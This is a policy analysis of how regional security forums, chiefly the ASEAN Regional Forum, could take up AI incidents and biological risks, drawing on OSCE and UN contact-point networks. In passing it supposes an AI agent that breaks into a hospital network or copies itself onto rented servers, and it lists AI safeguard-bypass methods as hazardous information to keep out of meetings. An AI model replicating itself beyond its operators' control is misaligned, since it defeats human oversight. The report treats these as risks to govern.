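### What the Manila Plan of Action permits

The current mandate is the ASEAN Regional Forum's *ARF Manila Plan of Action (2026–2036)*, which the ministers adopted in July 2026. Participants carry it out voluntarily and by consensus, and most of its action lines begin with a verb such as "promote" or "encourage". A sponsor can cite a line in a concept note to answer the complaint that the forum never agreed to discuss the subject, though an opponent can still object to the activity itself.

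Biological risks are reasonably well covered. Line 1.4.4 encourages compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and exchanges of views on "strengthening" it. Officials could use this line to discuss verification, although only the treaty's parties could adopt a verification system. Line 1.4.7 provides for sharing information, best practices and training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear "safety, security and risk reduction". Because it includes "safety", it covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks. It also mentions "exploring the possibility of developing early warning capacity". A sponsor could cite this to support a study of how a health ministry might alert its neighbours to a suspicious outbreak, but would struggle to justify building the alert network with it.

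Line 1.4.11, on military AI, is harder to interpret. It promotes cooperation on emerging technologies, "inter alia" lethal autonomous weapons systems, "in relation to" the work of the group of governmental experts in Geneva, and then adds AI "in the military domain". The last phrase may be a separate item, which would let the forum discuss software that advises commanders or sorts intelligence, or it may be limited by the reference to the Geneva group, which deals only with weapons. A sponsor will prefer the broader reading, and "inter alia" supports it by showing that the list isn't meant to be complete. But the line belongs to the non-proliferation and disarmament workstream, so the officials in the room will be arms-control specialists.

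The AI contact measure depends on line 1.5.3, which encourages information sharing, exchanges of best practices, study visits and capacity building to address "emerging threats related to the use of ICTs, including AI". This wording easily covers an AI agent that breaks into a hospital network or copies itself onto rented servers. The rest of the line is about crime, including online scams and the sexual exploitation of children, so some governments may want to limit the discussion to crime. The line also repeats that cooperation is "on the basis of consensus", although the whole plan already works that way, which suggests that someone was nervous about it.

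The plan has no line on frontier AI safety. It doesn't mention testing models before release, developers' safeguards, or what a government should do when a company loses control of a model. A sponsor can raise part of the subject through its effects, since line 1.5.3 applies if a model attacks computers and line 1.4.7 might apply if it helps somebody make a pathogen. Neither line offers a natural way to ask how the developer let it happen. Line 2.3 invites initiatives on "emerging challenges" in general, but that wording is too broad to persuade a government that wants to say no.

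All participants would have to consent to adding a line to the plan, and the ministers would have to adopt it. They could do so at any time, but the plan's reviews are scheduled for 2031 and 2036, and a frontier AI line before 2031 seems unlikely. The work plans of the individual workstreams offer an earlier opportunity, because the ministers have told the co-chairs to update them to match the new plan. The ICT security work plan is more overdue for an update than the non-proliferation one, which the forum updated in 2023 (ASEAN Regional Forum, 2024).

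Indonesia, Canada and India will co-chair the ICT meeting until 2029, and the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand co-chair the non-proliferation meeting for 2026–27. These are the six governments for a sponsor to visit first. Neither the United States nor China is a co-chair, which may make it easier for both to accept a draft.

The record of the previous plan favours the ICT route. The support group heard that, by May 2025, the ICT workstream had carried out all ten of its action lines, compared with five of thirteen for non-proliferation and 56 of 107 for the plan as a whole. These figures deserve some scepticism because the co-chairs assessed their own workstreams and, according to the report, many action lines were too vague to measure. Still, the ICT meeting seems more likely than the non-proliferation meeting to carry out its planned actions.

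### The October 2025 recommendations

In October 2025, ASEAN's foreign ministers adopted a companion to the Manila plan, the Recommendations to Revitalise the ARF. ASEAN's members drew up the recommendations among themselves and planned to inform the other participants afterwards, which reflects ASEAN's claim to be the forum's "primary driving force". So a government outside ASEAN, such as Canada or Japan, that wants to change how the forum works has to persuade some ASEAN governments before the formal discussion begins.

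The ministers have already cited the recommendations in making their exception for the United Kingdom. They also annexed the recommendations to their 2026 statement and treated them as a complement to the Manila plan, but concept notes must cite the plan itself. A sponsor can therefore mention the recommendations to show that its proposal fits the spirit of the reforms, but shouldn't rely on them as its mandate.

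The forum faced calls for reform in 2025. Its own advisers asked in April for more relevant work. *ARF Must Evolve As It Enters Next Phase* (Wan Razali, 2025) reports that analysts told the Malaysian news agency Bernama in October that the forum had to get beyond aspirational declarations and set measurable goals. The Manila plan promises action lines that are "specific, actionable and measurable", but "exploring the possibility" of something doesn't really meet that description. The forum could easily show that it meant what it promised by adopting a modest AI measure with a countable result, such as how many states have named a contact.

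### Four ways to get AI onto the agenda

The least demanding option is a one-off workshop. The forum has often used workshops for subjects with no established place in its work, including health security in Guam in 2022 and Ottawa in 2023, and outer space in 2025. AI appears in no title on its list since 2018, so even a single workshop would be new. The sponsor would learn which governments are interested and what they object to. But the workshop may lead to nothing further. In both 2025 and 2026, ministers complained that co-chairs had failed to submit their reports. Without those reports, the next group of officials may not know what the last one concluded.

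Adding an item to an existing workstream takes even less effort, because it needs no separate event. The co-chairs of the ICT meeting could put AI incidents on the agenda, and could add the subject to the updated work plan so that it comes up every year. However, the 2026 meeting on ICT security shared two days with its study group, and AI would have to compete for time with scams, critical infrastructure and the contact directory.

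Unlike an annual meeting, a study group can work on the same text repeatedly. The 2015 work plan provided for a study group on cyber confidence-building measures (CBMs), open to all participants and able to recommend measures by consensus. It held its second meeting in April 2018 and its sixteenth in April 2026. If the forum ever agrees on when a state should report an AI incident, this group is the most plausible place to draft the agreement. It could take on AI under line 1.5.3, which would be simpler than persuading 28 participants to create another group.

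A new workstream with its own Inter-Sessional Meeting would give AI the most prominence but would be the hardest option to obtain. It would need co-chairs every year and regular attendance from ministries that already cover five such meetings. The most recent of these, on ICT security, first met in 2018, three years after the work plan. A sponsor who starts with this request invites a debate about the forum's structure before members have discussed AI.

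A sponsor should probably hold a workshop and seek a place in the ICT work plan in the first year, then move on to the study group if the workshop goes well. It should ask for a new workstream only when the existing one can't take on more work.

The OSCE took a more direct approach to cyber security. In April 2012 its Permanent Council, the body of ambassadors that meets regularly in Vienna, set up an informal working group open to all participating states and asked it to draft a set of CBMs. The council adopted eleven in December 2013, about twenty months later. Three years after its work plan, the ARF was still discussing its proposals one by one.

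Two differences in procedure help explain the gap. OSCE delegations live in Vienna and can return to a disputed sentence the following week, whereas most ARF officials fly in for a couple of days. The OSCE group also negotiated one package, so a state could accept a measure it disliked in return for one it wanted. Each ARF proposal needs its own co-chairs and its own consensus, which leaves less to trade. Timing may have mattered too, since the OSCE agreed its first measures a few months before Russia annexed Crimea. But its states adopted five more in 2016, when relations were far worse, so an established working group may be able to continue through a crisis that would have prevented its creation.

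### Finding words that nobody will veto

Before the OSCE could agree on measures, its states had to decide what to call the subject. Western governments used "cyber security" to mean protecting networks and data. Russia preferred "information security", which can also cover what people write and broadcast over those networks. Western diplomats worried that adopting the Russian term would lend support to censorship. The states compromised on "cyber/ICT security", which kept the Western word "cyber" and added "ICT", a term for the technology that doesn't mention content. The slash left open whether the two terms meant the same thing.

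The ARF has its own formula, "security of and in the use of" ICTs. Its meaning seems not to have been fully settled, since the forum held workshops on terminology in 2022 and 2023 and the Manila plan calls for the discussion to continue. A compromise term lets work begin but usually leaves some disagreements unresolved. Two governments may discover during an incident that they never agreed on whether the term covered, for example, large volumes of AI-written propaganda.

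Qualifiers also help proposals win support. In 2018 participants disagreed about how many contacts each state should name for ICT incidents. Up to four were on offer: diplomatic, technical, national security and law enforcement. The revised proposal won support partly because it was voluntary and non-binding and left room for different national arrangements, so participants didn't have to agree on the right number.

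The AI measure would probably fail if it were titled a "regional early-warning regime for loss of control of frontier AI". "Regime" suggests obligations, which would alarm Washington. "Loss of control" implies that a developer, most likely an American or Chinese one, is at fault, and "frontier" has no agreed boundary. Nearly the same directory could be given the duller title "voluntary exchange of contact details for incidents related to the use of ICTs, including AI". Most of those words come from line 1.5.3, so a state that objected would have to explain what was wrong with language its own minister had approved.

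Bland wording can become too vague to use. An official on night duty has to know whether a strange intrusion is worth a call. The sponsor can keep the title general and attach a few invented examples, labelled as illustrations, of incidents that states might wish to report. Governments may accept such examples even if they would never agree to a definition.

### Who should be in the room

Foreign ministries have to take part because they run the forum and speak for their governments in it, but they usually know the least about the technology. A delegation made up only of diplomats can agree that AI incidents are worrying but cannot say whether the national computer emergency team would be able to trace one. The best way to decide whom to invite is to identify who would have to carry out the measure under discussion.

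For the AI directory, that points to the technical agencies. The Manila plan already asks participants to take account of the ASEAN Regional Computer Emergency Response Team, through which national teams share information about incidents. Some countries also have institutes that test AI models. Technical staff can explain what a useful notice would contain, and they often have professional ties that survive bad relations between their governments. They are seldom allowed to decide whether to notify a rival, so they need to work with a diplomat.

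Defence ministries are essential to talks on military AI, because a promise about how forces will respond to a stray autonomous boat is worth little without them. The ARF already has a yearly meeting of heads of defence colleges, which in January 2025 discussed how critical technologies influence defence leadership, and a Defence Officials' Dialogue, which discussed emerging technologies that May. But the same officers may do harm in a meeting about disease, because a health official who would admit a laboratory leak to a neighbouring country might be less frank with a general present.

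Organizers need to invite health bodies deliberately, because the forum's usual contacts don't work with them. The ministers' 2026 statement mentions two regional bodies, the ASEAN Centre for Public Health Emergencies and Emerging Diseases and the ASEAN Biological Threats Surveillance Centre. Discussions of outbreaks that begin in livestock should also include the agriculture ministry. Independent scientists can explain what evidence would distinguish a natural outbreak from an accident, which officials may hesitate to do while a real case is in dispute. It helps to choose scientists from several countries who will say when they don't know.

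AI companies are the hardest participants to include. They may know things about an incident that the victim's government doesn't, as the Medicare case suggests, but they also have commercial reasons to play down failures and resist new duties. A sponsor can invite them to brief officials and answer questions, then ask them to leave before governments discuss what to do. If only American firms come, Chinese officials may see the session as advocacy for American products, so at least one developer from each country should attend. Companies should not have access to the notices that governments later send each other.

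### Officials, experts, or both

Choosing where these people meet involves a trade-off between authority and candour. In Track 1, officials can commit their governments, which makes them careful. In March 2025, for example, the ICT study group split into breakout groups to discuss its future work informally, and the support group later recorded an observation that breakout groups were not in line with the Guide. If that kind of informality draws a complaint, officials are unlikely to volunteer what went wrong in their last AI incident.

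In Track 2, by contrast, outside experts can describe a government's mistakes openly, but the government is free to ignore them. The region's main Track 2 network, the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), has begun to touch on AI through arms control. Pacific Forum's *2026 CSCAP Study Group on Nonproliferation and Disarmament in the Asia Pacific* (2026) counts the American-led 2023 declaration on the responsible military use of AI as a success, and notes broad support for keeping a human "in the loop". Line 1.4.10 of the Manila plan names CSCAP as a source of help for the non-proliferation meeting. The ICT section has no equivalent line, though line 3.6 invites Track 1.5 and Track 2 contributions across the forum.

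The forum also has its own advisers, the Experts and Eminent Persons, whose standing is somewhere between that of officials and outsiders. Governments co-chair their annual meeting, which the forum counts among its Track 1 activities, but the members' job is to offer ideas. The ASEAN Regional Forum's *Recommendations of the 17th Meeting of the ARF Experts and Eminent Persons* (2025) called for more work on digital security, including its implications for AI. The experts also suggested virtual study groups that would meet between the annual sessions, and asked the ministers to clarify how best to use the group. That they still need to ask this, after meeting since the 2000s, suggests the group has had little influence.

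Its procedure may be part of the reason, since advice that goes through several rounds of review tends to lose its uncomfortable points. The experts' 2025 recommendations went to all participants for comment, then to senior officials for endorsement, and then to the ministers, who "noted" them. In 2026 the ministers said they looked forward to more collaboration with Track 2 bodies "as deemed appropriate by their respective governments", which lets each government restrain its own experts.

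A Track 1.5 meeting looks like the best first setting for the AI measure because officials can speak more freely and hear from engineers, and the people who draft the concept note can attend. The sponsor could hold a closed session the day before the ICT meeting, when the officials are already in town. The Philippines and Australia did much the same when they held their workshop on critical information infrastructure in Manila two days before the 2026 ICT meeting.

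The other tracks can support it. One of the experts' proposed virtual study groups could collect past AI incidents over the preceding winter, and CSCAP could take up the military questions, which are too sensitive for an early official meeting. Officials still have to make the agreement itself in Track 1, since only they can put a telephone number in a directory and promise that someone will answer it.

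### Rules on attribution and on hazardous information

"Attribution" has two meanings in these meetings, and organisers need a rule for each. The first is identifying who said what. Track 1.5 and Track 2 meetings usually handle this with the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or whom that person represents. The rule encourages frankness, but it can't stop delegates from reporting privately to their own ministries, and speakers should assume that some will.

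The rule has to be compatible with the forum's reporting requirements. The ministers want a summary report from every activity, and the ARF Unit has circulated a template. Co-chairs should announce at the start that the report will list topics and suggestions without linking them to speakers. If they wait until the draft circulates, governments will argue over each sentence, and the report may never be submitted, as has happened with many others.

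Attribution can also mean assigning blame for an attack. If one delegation uses a workshop to accuse another of an intrusion, the accusation will take up the rest of the day. The sponsor can ask everyone to work from invented incidents in invented countries and to raise real accusations bilaterally. The drawback is that real cases are the ones people most need to understand. A reasonable exception is to let a government present an incident on its own territory, provided it describes what happened and how it responded but does not say who was responsible.

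Hazardous information is anything that would help a listener cause the harm under discussion, such as the steps for making a pathogen more transmissible, an unpatched software flaw, or a method for getting an AI model to ignore its safeguards. Officials rarely need such details. To plan a response to an outbreak, they need to know how quickly it spreads and which laboratory can identify the pathogen. In January 2026 the Philippines and the United States ran an ARF training course in Manila on designing exercises against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism. The writers of such an exercise can give an imaginary agent symptoms and an incubation period without describing how it was made.

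One named person with technical knowledge should read every presentation beforehand and have the power to remove material. Diplomats may not recognise a dangerous slide, and a speaker who has worked on a problem for years may no longer notice which parts are dangerous. Anyone who finds a flaw should report it to the developer and raise it in a meeting only after it is fixed. North Korea is entitled to attend as a participant in the forum, and copies of the slides will go to all 28 governments, so speakers should leave out anything they would not give to every one of them.

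## Building and testing a network of contact points

After ministers approve a directory, someone has to fill it with names and check whether those people answer. The best example to learn from is the OSCE's network of contacts for cyber incidents, which it has been building since 2013. More is publicly known about this network than about its counterparts elsewhere. An AI directory would need much the same steps.

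The network rests on four of the OSCE's 16 cyber measures. States name contacts under measure 8. Measure 10 lets them exchange messages over the OSCE's existing secure system, and measure 13 produced standard forms for those messages. Measure 3 allows a government that suspects another to ask for consultations.

### Naming contacts and keeping the list current

Each state should name at least two people, a technical contact and a policy contact, because in a serious case each needs the other. The technical contact, usually in the national computer emergency team, can read a log file and get a server disconnected. The policy contact, usually in the foreign ministry, can speak for the government.

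Before a government nominates contact points, it should settle which officials will decide what to tell a foreign caller. *Preparing for cyber crises before they occur* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes tabletop exercises that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has run in eight Asia-Pacific countries to test national cyber crisis plans and clarify roles. Such an exercise can show, for instance, that two agencies each expected the other to answer the call.

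According to Pleil, around 60% of the 57 OSCE states had named a contact in 2015, and all but one now have. The 2015 figure is a little uncertain because the OSCE's tenth-anniversary booklet gives 61% as the share of states that had carried out at least one of the 16 measures, which isn't quite the same thing. The current figure is firmer, but it counts states with a contact of either kind, so it doesn't show how many have both. Pleil attributes the growth largely to years of outreach and training by the OSCE secretariat.

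A complete list starts going out of date immediately, because officials change jobs. OSCE states have agreed to update their entries every year and to report any change within 30 days. Suppose 56 states each name two people, who stay in their posts for three years on average. About three of the 112 will leave every month, so about three entries will be wrong at any time if every government waits until the last permitted day to report changes. That is tolerable unless someone needs to reach one of those contacts. Governments can reduce the risk by listing a duty desk's number and a shared mailbox alongside each name.

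### Message forms and a secure channel

OSCE states have agreed on nine templates for purposes including reporting an incident, asking for information, expressing concern and seeking consultations. A template helps an official writing in a second language include what the other side needs. It also shows whether a message is a question or a complaint, so the recipient doesn't have to guess from the tone.

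A useful request for information would include the time and time zone of the incident, the systems affected, the technical traces found, the help wanted and who is allowed to see the message. It should also include the incident's severity, which is harder to convey because governments rank incidents differently. Pleil counts 35 OSCE states that have a national severity scale or are developing one.

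The message then needs a safe route, since an intruder may be reading the victim's email. The OSCE Communications Network links computers in the states' capitals. In 2013 the states agreed to explore using this existing system for cyber incidents, but they did not approve that use until 2017. Most states are now connected, but only some use it regularly for cyber matters, mostly to send threat reports.

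### Testing, meeting and exercising

The secretariat has run communication checks since 2016 and now holds them twice a year. In the simplest kind, contacts have 24 hours to confirm their details. In the more demanding kind, they have 48 hours to work through a fictional cross-border incident, using the templates and sometimes consulting other agencies or other countries' contacts. The secretariat then reports participation and response times to the states without naming anyone.

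Anonymity probably makes governments more willing to take part, but it also means that a state can learn that the network as a whole is doing well without learning whether the neighbour it worries about ever answers. The state can find that out by placing its own test call.

Pleil describes the OSCE's response rate as good overall but gives no number. The time limits are also generous, so a contact who always replies after 23 hours would pass every basic check but be too slow to help during an attack on a power grid. The OSCE, or a forum copying it, could add an occasional weekend test with a two-hour limit. More states would fail this test, but organisers would learn which contacts can respond quickly.

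People are more likely to answer a call from somebody they have met. The contacts have held annual conferences since 2019, and 86 of them from 51 states came to Vienna on 10–12 June 2024. According to the OSCE, they discussed the network's future and, in an exercise led by the Dutch National Cybersecurity Centre, mapped the organisations involved in cyber security in their own countries and compared the results. Szilvia Tóth, the OSCE's cyber security officer, called the network "not simply a virtual phonebook". The secretariat also arranges visits between countries. Cybil Portal's *OSCE CBM8 Crisis Prevention and Communications Network* says one purpose of the original visits was to increase transparency between states that are not like-minded, which are the pairs most likely to need the network.

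Outside donors pay for much of this, and the Netherlands and the United States funded the 2024 meeting. OSCE's *Strengthening the Work of the Confidence-Building Measure 8 Point of Contact* lists the current project as ending on 31 December 2026. Cybil Portal had listed it as ending in December 2023, so donors seem to have extended it once already. The OSCE page also describes the network as having "significant untapped potential", a more modest assessment than Tóth's.

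Exercises come last because they depend on everything else. Germany and Switzerland, which volunteered to develop measure 3, first wrote procedures for requesting information and consultations, because the OSCE's existing crisis procedures dealt with conventional forces and did not suit cyber incidents. States tried the procedures in a tabletop exercise in 2024. A second exercise in 2025 was more realistic because it added the contacts, secure network and templates.

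### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose two neighbouring OSCE states, Arland and Belmark, are on bad terms, and Belmark's army is holding an exercise near the border. One Saturday in January, the district heating fails in Arland's second-largest city.

- *02:00.* Engineers find that somebody has logged into the control system and switched off the boilers. The commands came from a rented server in Belmark. Arland's own teams isolate the system, and no OSCE measure applies yet.
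- *04:00.* Arland's technical contact finds her counterpart in the directory and telephones him (measure 8). She asks him to disconnect the server and keep its records. She then sends the form for requesting information (measure 13) over the Communications Network (measure 10), because it describes a flaw that Arland has not yet repaired. She also wakes Arland's policy contact.
- *05:00.* Belmark's technical contact confirms that he has the message and promises an answer by 09:00. He knows nothing useful yet, but Arland now knows that somebody is working on it.
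- *07:00.* A second city loses its heating. Arland's defence minister wants to announce that Belmark has attacked. The policy contact persuades him to wait and sends Belmark's foreign ministry the form for expressing concern (measures 8, 10 and 13). It mentions the military exercise and states that Arland has not decided who is responsible.
- *09:00.* Belmark reports that an unknown customer rented the server with a stolen credit card and controlled it from a third country. Arland can't check this. The account fits a criminal, but it also fits a Belmark intelligence officer who has covered his tracks.
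- *10:00.* Arland asks for consultations (measure 3), using the form for that purpose.
- *13:00.* Diplomats and engineers from both sides talk by video. Belmark hands over the server's records and says that the army exercise is unrelated and ends on Tuesday. Arland agrees to make no public accusation before Monday.
- *16:00.* Arland sends an incident report to the other states on the network (measures 10 and 13), so that cities with the same heating controls can protect them. It sends the third country a separate request for information.

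By Saturday afternoon Arland still doesn't know who did it, but it has gained two days to examine the records, and its defence minister has not committed the government to an explanation that may be wrong. A contact network can achieve little more than this in such a case.

The sequence could have failed at several points. Belmark's technical contact might have switched off his phone for the weekend, or his superiors might have forbidden him to reply. The measures are voluntary and set no deadline for answering a real message, since the 24- and 48-hour limits apply only to the checks. If Belmark had ordered the attack, it could have used the consultations to mislead Arland and find out how much Arland knew.

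### What states have used the network for

The OSCE secretariat doesn't track how often states use its directory, but Pleil found three cases that governments had described publicly. Kazakhstan asked another state for information during a cyber incident. The Czech Republic warned its OSCE partners during the COVID-19 pandemic about malicious activity against hospitals. Germany has shared information about major incidents since May 2022, including the 2023 attack on Südwestfalen-IT, which provides computer services to local authorities in North Rhine-Westphalia.

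The Czech and German messages were warnings, which help the recipients and accuse nobody. They show that the network can carry useful information, though the senders could have reached many of the same countries through the EU or NATO. Kazakhstan's request is closer to what Arland needed. Pleil doesn't name the other state or say whether it answered.

She does say that no state has used the consultation measure in a real case. The only evidence that it works therefore comes from two exercises, where officials have little reason to lie or stay silent. States have had plenty of occasions to use it, such as in December 2015, two years after they adopted the measure, when hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The detailed procedures came later, so the early years may not be a fair test. But governments that suspect each other may also prefer to use an embassy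 or an intelligence channel, or may see no point in asking.

### The networks in Asia, the Americas and the UN

Three other networks do similar work. The figures below come mainly from Pleil.

| Network | Coverage | How the list stays current | Tests | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCE | 56 of 57 states | Online platform; changes due within 30 days | Twice a year, with 24 or 48 hours to reply | "Good", no figure |
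| ASEAN Regional Forum | 20 of the then 27 participants by 2024 | Digital list, checked and recirculated at study group meetings | Periodic, by Malaysia and Australia | No figure known |
| Organization of American States | 84 policy contacts by 2025, 22 of them in foreign ministries | Secure web portal, open only to the contacts | Regular, by the secretariat | "Consistently high", no figure |
| United Nations | About 120 states and 300 contacts by mid-2025 | Password-protected website; yearly reminder | Twice a year, with 48 hours to reply | 60–70% in 2024 |

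The ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) directory grew out of a workshop that Malaysia and Australia held in 2014. Each entry gives the contact's seniority, languages and hours of availability. Callers should approach senior officials only about incidents that matter for regional security. The study group that recirculates the list meets twice a year, so an entry can stay wrong for about six months. The contacts held their first dedicated meeting in 2024, when the organisers announced plans to extend the connectivity tests to senior officials.

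The members of the Organization of American States (OAS) have dealt more directly with the fear that a call will give offence. They have agreed that a call is not an accusation, since an attack often passes through a country whose government had no part in it. The caller gives a name and office, states that the call is an inquiry under the organisation's second cyber measure, describes the incident and says how urgent it is. The recipient either answers at once or estimates when an answer will come.

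Several Latin American governments have called the Conti gang's 2022 ransomware campaign, which crippled Costa Rica's government, a turning point for regional cooperation, saying it showed the need to share information quickly. This supports having the network but doesn't show how well it performed at the time. Chile has described the network's usefulness more broadly, reporting that contacts have answered other states' queries, requested information on attacks and coordinated positions for international meetings.

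The UN opened its global directory of contact points in May 2024 with contacts from 92 states, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). The website holds only the contact details, and two governments that want to talk choose their own channel. They are supposed to keep what they exchange confidential unless both agree to share it. An online exercise in March 2025 simulated using the directory across time zones.

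The UN's network is the only one of the four with a known response rate. In 2024 the rate was 60–70%, so at least three in ten contact points did not confirm receipt within two days. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), a summary of a UN session that February, nevertheless describes the December 2024 test as successful.

The reliability of contacts matters more when an incident involves several countries. Suppose a government needs answers from three others, and each contact independently has a 65% chance of replying in time. If each country has named one contact, the chance that all three countries reply is 0.65³, or about 27%. If each has named two and either can answer, a country's chance of replying rises to 1 − 0.35², or about 88%, and the chance that all three reply rises to about 68%. The real gain from a second contact is probably smaller, because a public holiday or an order to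 stay silent affects both people. A real emergency might also get a better response than a routine test. Even so, naming a second contact takes little effort and improves the chance of a reply.

### Whether regional directories still add anything

A small foreign ministry could reasonably ask why it should maintain entries in two directories, since many states have named the same people in both and the second entry often adds nothing new. Vanuatu raised the wider problem at the UN in July 2026, when its delegate welcomed the growing number of channels but worried about their coherence, according to the UN transcript. The delegate mentioned the global directory and the round-the-clock network under the new UN cybercrime convention.

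In a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the European Union described the global directory as a tool for states that lack other direct means of contact. CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* adds that the EU wants the directory to complement national, regional and bilateral channels. Russia also supports improving the directory, but wants legally binding agreements on information security as well. It has proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices to build skills in developing countries, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), the account of a Russian association that took part.

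The OSCE network is clearly still useful alongside the UN's. Its members have agreed on templates, whereas the UN was still discussing its own when Pleil wrote in December 2025. They also have a secure system, a consultation procedure and a yearly meeting where the contacts get to know one another. The UN would struggle to hold such a meeting for 300 people spread across every time zone.

The case for the ARF's directory is weaker. Its calling procedure, written in 2019, is almost word for word the same as the one the UN adopted in 2023. The forum may have influenced the global text, but its members could now follow the same steps without it. Its list of senior officials for the most serious incidents is still distinctive, as is its provision that two states may bring in a mediator. The forum's officials already meet twice a year, so it is cheap to bring the contacts together.

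A region that has a working network should keep it and let states submit one set of names for both the regional directory and the UN's. OAS members have discussed aligning their directory with the UN's, and the idea was well received. A region without a network would probably do better to get its members into the UN directory first and spend its own money on meetings and exercises. About 70 UN members had not named a contact for the UN directory by mid-2025.

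Governments also need to decide which channel serves which purpose. Police can use the cybercrime network to preserve evidence, and emergency teams can go on exchanging technical warnings directly. That leaves the directory for cases in which one government suspects another or can't find anyone else to call. States could take this up at the UN's next thematic meetings, scheduled for 7–11 December 2026 (Global Partners Digital, 2026). However, the two groups due to meet then deal with threats to critical infrastructure and with building national capacity (UNIDIR, *GM summaries*), not specifically with confidence-building measures.

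### Common faults and their signs

Outdated contacts are the easiest fault to detect, because messages bounce, someone else answers the phone, or a country reports no change of staff for several years. If a state misses two checks in a row, the organisers should phone its embassy rather than send a third email to an address that may no longer work.

Contacts without authority are harder to spot because they often reply promptly, confirming their details within the hour. They do badly in longer scenarios, where they need a decision from someone else, and in a real incident they promise to consult their superiors and don't call back. A scenario that requires approval from a minister or senior official will expose the problem. To fix it, the contact's own government has to write down what the contact may say without asking.

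A contact who has passed every test may still not answer in a crisis. One warning sign is that a country's engineers keep answering while its diplomats stop, which suggests a political decision more than a technical fault. Another is that replies slow down whenever relations worsen. No secretariat can force a government to respond, so the caller should have a second route ready, such as an embassy or a third country that both sides trust. The caller should also avoid treating silence as an admission of guilt, because in the first hours of an attack the other government may not know what has happened.

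Using the network to make accusations could do the most lasting damage, because officials who expect a trap will stop answering. Pleil notes that states at the UN have already discussed misuse of the global directory, and cites statements by France and Germany. An accusatory message typically contains a charge but no technical details and no question the recipient could answer. The sender may copy it to dozens of governments, or quote it to the press before the recipient has had time to reply. Forums can borrow the OAS rule that a call implies no guilt, and add that neither side will publish an exchange without the other's consent. A government can still accuse another publicly, but it should use a press conference rather than the directory.

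## Using a regional forum to reduce biological risks

A doctor who sees the first cases of a strange pneumonia reports them to the health ministry. If a neighbouring country suspects that the disease came from a weapons laboratory, its complaint goes to the foreign ministry, while the people who know most about biological weapons probably work for the defence ministry. In many countries these officials rarely meet. Regional forums tend to keep them apart too, because each ministry sends its own people to its own meetings. A sponsor that wants to work on biological risks therefore has to start by finding out which officials do not attend its forum.

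### Who owns an outbreak

| Region | Who handles outbreaks | Who handles weapons and terrorism | What falls between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asia and the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) | ASEAN health ministers and their centres | ARF meetings on non-proliferation and on counter-terrorism; ASEAN defence ministers | An outbreak that a neighbour finds suspicious |
| Americas | Pan American Health Organization | Inter-American Committee against Terrorism, part of the Organization of American States (OAS) | Joint work by doctors and police on one case |
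| Africa | Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency | African Union peace and security officials; Africa CDC for laboratory security | Accusations between governments |
| OSCE area | The World Health Organization (WHO) and, for EU members, the EU's disease agency | OSCE security officials in Vienna | Almost all the health side |

In Southeast Asia, health ministers are responsible for preparing for health emergencies and made this part of their agenda for 2026–2030, according to Bernama's *ASEAN Launches ASHA 2026-2030 To Bolster Regional Health Resilience*. ASEAN (2024), which sets out how members should coordinate in such an emergency, cites the International Health Regulations, the WHO's rules on reporting disease. The ARF treats the same subject as a weapons issue. In July 2026 its ministers listed ASEAN's two disease centres among bodies "dedicated to non-proliferation of weapons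 of mass destruction" and to peaceful technology. The forum's Manila plan covers biological risks under counter-terrorism, non-proliferation and disaster relief.

No single institution is responsible for dealing with an outbreak of uncertain origin. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency, whatever the cause. The WHO can help to stop the disease, but it doesn't rule on whether a state has broken the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). A state that suspects a violation can ask for consultations under the treaty or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate an alleged attack. To choose among these routes, a government needs some idea of what kind of event it faces, which it may not have in the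 first week.

The division also causes practical problems. Hospital staff want to treat patients and disinfect the ward, whereas police investigators want sealed samples and a record of everyone who has handled them. If the hospital throws away early samples, it may be impossible to establish the outbreak's origin later. Farm diseases involve another ministry. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that measures under the treaty must cover threats to agriculture and materiel, and risks that AI makes possible, as well as human disease.

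At the World Health Summit in October 2026, health officials and pharmaceutical executives urged governments to treat pandemic preparedness as "biodefence", a national security asset (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). This framing might well attract funding, including for the executives' own companies. But it could backfire in a forum of rival states, because a vaccine plant described as a biodefence asset looks more like a military site to neighbouring countries. A forum would do better to keep treating preparedness as a health issue and include security officials in the discussions.

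### Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

The easiest measure for a forum to support is an existing one, the annual declarations of certain activities that parties to the BWC are supposed to make to one another. The parties agreed on these declarations, also called confidence-building measures, at the 1986 review conference and revised them in 1991 and 2011, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022).

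The six forms cover high-containment laboratories and biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, publication of research, national laws, past offensive programmes, and vaccine plants. A government with nothing to report on a form can tick a box to say so. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit*, returns for the previous calendar year are due by 15 April, and the unit prefers a late return to none.

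Participation has been poor. *BWC confidence-building measures* reports that no more than half the parties filed declarations in any year before 2021, and suggests that disagreement over whether the declarations are obligatory or merely encouraged has kept the numbers down. The division between ministries probably contributes too, since the foreign ministry usually sends the forms, but the health ministry knows about the laboratories and the defence ministry about biodefence.

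A forum could hold a two-day working session each February. Each country would send its foreign ministry's treaty official and somebody who knows its laboratories. They would bring a half-finished draft of their country's filing and work on it beside officials from a country that files every year. Countries would not have to negotiate anything new, since every Asia-Pacific country has now joined the treaty, which had 189 parties by May 2025 according to CBW Events (2025), a series of reports on the talks by the analyst Richard Guthrie. The forum could easily measure the result by counting the countries that file by April.

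CBW Events notes broad agreement that declarations contain too little detail to show whether a state is complying, so more of them would not amount to verification. No treaty body is responsible for analysing them, and a country may file for years without being questioned. A forum could ask a university to summarise the region's public declarations and point out gaps, such as a laboratory that appears one year and is missing the next. The forum would need to raise each query privately with the country concerned first, because a published list of discrepancies would lead governments to declare less.

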